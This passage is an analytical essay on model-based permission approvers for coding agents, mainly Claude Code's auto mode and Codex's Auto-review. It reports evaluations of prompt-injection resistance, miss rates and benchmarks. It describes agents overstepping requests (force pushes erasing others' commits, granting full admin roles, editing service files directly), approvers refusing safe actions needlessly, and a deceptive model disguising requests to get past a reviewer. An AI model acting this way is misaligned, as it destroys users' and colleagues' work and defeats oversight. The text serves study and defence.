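Because tool results are left out, when the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`, the approver can't check whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The approver can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text was part of a tool call. But it doesn't see a Makefile that came with the repository, even if the agent has read it, so it receives the same material for `make clean` in workspace A as in workspace B.

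Claude Code now gives the approver a few facts separately. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it provides the repository's current git status. Before a push, it indicates whether the destination is public or private. These additions help with git, but somebody at Anthropic had to anticipate the need for each one.

A subagent receives the main agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so any task the main agent hands over would look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the handover itself, while the approver can still compare it with what the user wrote, and then reviews the subagent's actions when it finishes. Wang's token could only be used to check whether a subagent was using somebody else's approval, whereas the approver can also judge whether the user would want the subagent to do the work.

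### What happens after a refusal

When the approver blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or stops if the run is scripted and nobody is there to ask.

This keeps a needless block from ending a long task. But the user may never learn that the approver and the agent disagreed about what the request meant. In Microsoft's "Assisted permissions" for VS Code, a model judges each call, but the person instead decides about any call it doesn't approve. If refusals are as rare as in Anthropic's figures, a person could probably consider each one carefully.

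### What "clean up the PR" permits

The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. Auto mode blocked about 40 of them. Anthropic also tested 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the approver missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

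In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user wrote "Clean up the PR", and the approver treated this as permission for a force push.

Suppose a pull request contains eight commits, several of which only fix typos in earlier ones. The agent could clean it up by removing leftover debugging code or by combining the eight commits into one. Combining them rewrites the branch's history, so the server will reject an ordinary push and the agent will propose a force push. That is harmless if only the user is working on the branch, but it could erase a commit that a colleague has added since the agent last checked.

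Many developers would mean this by "clean up", so the request may well cover the force push on the intention account. On Dougherty's account it probably doesn't yet, because the words fit several actions and a mistake could destroy someone else's work. The agent should check for new commits or ask before pushing.

Anthropic's current rules are closer to O'Neill's view that consent applies to particular propositions. The user has to describe the exact action before the approver will override one of its ordinary blocks, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. This is a good rule for destructive actions, because a user who wants the force push can say so in one more message. However, a user can name the action without knowing everything important about it. Someone who writes "force-push this branch" may not know about the colleague's commit either.

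Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but asking is the best way to find out what the user meant by "clean up."

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. It decides in the person's place only when Codex asks for something beyond its existing permissions, mostly to run a command outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

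The reviewer is a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. According to OpenAI, the reviewer reads more than auto mode's approver does, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. It can also make its own read-only checks, so in principle it could open a Makefile before deciding, but it rarely makes any. Reading more also leaves it more exposed to a persuasive agent or an injected instruction, which is why Anthropic removes the messages and tool results from what its approver sees.

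Auto-review wouldn't normally review `make clean`, because the command deletes `src/` inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits it. It is better suited to judging whether the user's request covers actions such as an upload or a change to another machine.

OpenAI measured how often Auto-review refuses needlessly by testing it on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This test assumes the users were right to approve, which is doubtful if many people approve without reading. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections in three serious categories, and 90.2% when OpenAI included other kinds, such as deleting or altering data. OpenAI says most of the additional injections it missed were not serious enough to block.

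If Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Trębacz and colleagues don't present the system as a security guarantee. Their testers found ways to mislead it, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. In its own deployment, OpenAI also requires the sandbox and restricts network access.

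### The August results

In August 2026, Anthropic published further evidence when it made auto mode the default for many users. One comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones.

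The difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that switching modes would cut a given user's risk by more than half. Anthropic did the analysis itself and didn't assign users to either mode. It recommends that people review actions themselves on high-stakes production systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented nothing.

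Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On those, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic didn't report how many more harmless actions the stricter version of auto mode blocked.

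A third evaluation compared auto mode with Auto-review. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of this gap comes from the underlying models. When Trajectory Labs turned the approvers off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Turning on Auto-review and the sandbox together cut the success rate of attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds, so Auto-review may not explain the whole drop. The scenarios used a browser integration that Trajectory Labs had built, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon after the test. No attack succeeded against auto mode in the test, but a researcher reported successful attacks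 later that month, in small samples, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Independent tests of auto mode

The hardest independent test focuses on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many things they might refer to, and whether they involve production systems. For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also holds jobs for other tickets and other people.

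Each request ran once in Claude Code, with simulated tools. A model then checked every action that changed something against a fixed list of permitted targets. A human reviewed 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the approver reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
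| The 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits partly result from how the test was set up. The simulated services kept their records in files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the right command, it often edited those files directly. Few ordinary projects work like this, but some keep the configuration of live infrastructure in the repository, where an edit can have serious effects once another system applies it.

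The 70.3% is more worrying because the approver did review those actions. It blocked more unsafe actions on production systems, but the share of safe actions it blocked also rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues infer that the approver responds more to signs of danger, such as a command that deletes many things at once, than to whether the user authorised the particular target. That fits Anthropic's account of its own misses. The approver also probably could not do much better without tool results, which often show who owns a job.

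Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. One request says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the benchmark treats this as permission to cancel the job. Under Anthropic's rules it arguably isn't, so a block that counts as an error may have been correct. The benchmark also deliberately includes unsafe actions that are unusually close to safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, and against applying them to ordinary work. They tested the version from April 2026, so later changes may have helped.

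An agent's overall results depend on how often it overreaches and on what the approver catches. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured overreach with OverEager-Bench, a set of 500 harmless requests, each with a safe way to do the job. One asks the agent to tidy a directory that includes `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials. They turned off the permission checks and ran about 7,500 trials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request in 27.7% of its scenarios, while the same model in OpenHands did so in 1.1%. These figures show that an approver can have many overreaching actions to catch even when nobody is attacking, though they don't measure how often approvers make mistakes.

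Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating the limits of a request helps. In a set of 76 scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the user consented to raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In a broader test with the first model, the effect was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating a limit takes the user one sentence and gives an approver clearer evidence, so it seems worth doing even if the benefit is small.

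When tests in *Ajar* (2026) put an instruction in the user's own input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is mostly intended, since the user's words authorise actions, but it leaves little protection for someone who pastes in text they haven't read. In a separate study, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on SABER with a different model as its approver, and 14.8% of tasks ended in harm. Replacing that approver with Caper, which is also given a command's effects, reduced the figure to 10.0%.

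None of these tests isolates the mistake about consent. To do that, a test would keep the proposed action the same and change only what the user had authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this, with four versions of the authorisation for each of 40 scenarios.

### Turning the task into rules first

A model can also write rules from the request at the start, which ordinary software then enforces, as in Progent. Wu and colleagues group Progent with Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), which writes a policy for each task. AC4A, another system tested in *Ajar*, has a model write permissions from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools.

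Fixed rules give the same call the same answer every time, and a file the agent reads later can't change that answer. The user can also review the rules before work begins. If the model wrongly decides that "clean up the PR" includes a force push, the mistake appears in a list the user can correct, whereas in auto mode the model makes the same mistake during the task without the user seeing it.

But the model has to decide what the task needs before anyone has looked at the code. An agent fixing a login bug may discover that it needs to start a database or install a missing package. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called AuthBench, models setting permissions in advance withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't.

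For shell commands, a rule that permits `make clean` also has the same weakness whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Judgment and predictability

The best argument for a model approver is that it can detect an unwanted action that nobody wrote a rule for. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. A prefix rule for the cloud provider's commands would probably have treated both roles alike. The approver can also detect the same deletion in a shell command and a Python script, which most text rules cannot do.

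This flexibility makes its decisions hard to predict. A user can work out whether `git push *` matches a command, but has no similar way to work out whether a model will judge that their request covers it. The model's decision can also change when the vendor updates the software. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions auto mode would block. Its current documentation says that auto mode allows ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. The new default may be better, but a user who learned the old one could be relying on a check that no longer happens.

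For actions like this, a user can combine the two approaches. An ask rule for `git push *` still prompts the user in auto mode, and the approver judges only the pushes the rule misses.

Anthropic advises users to use auto mode when they trust the general direction of the work, and to review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is reasonable when users can tell in advance which tasks are high-stakes, but it helps less with a request like "cancel my stale job", which sounds routine but becomes high-stakes if the agent picks a job that belongs to someone else.
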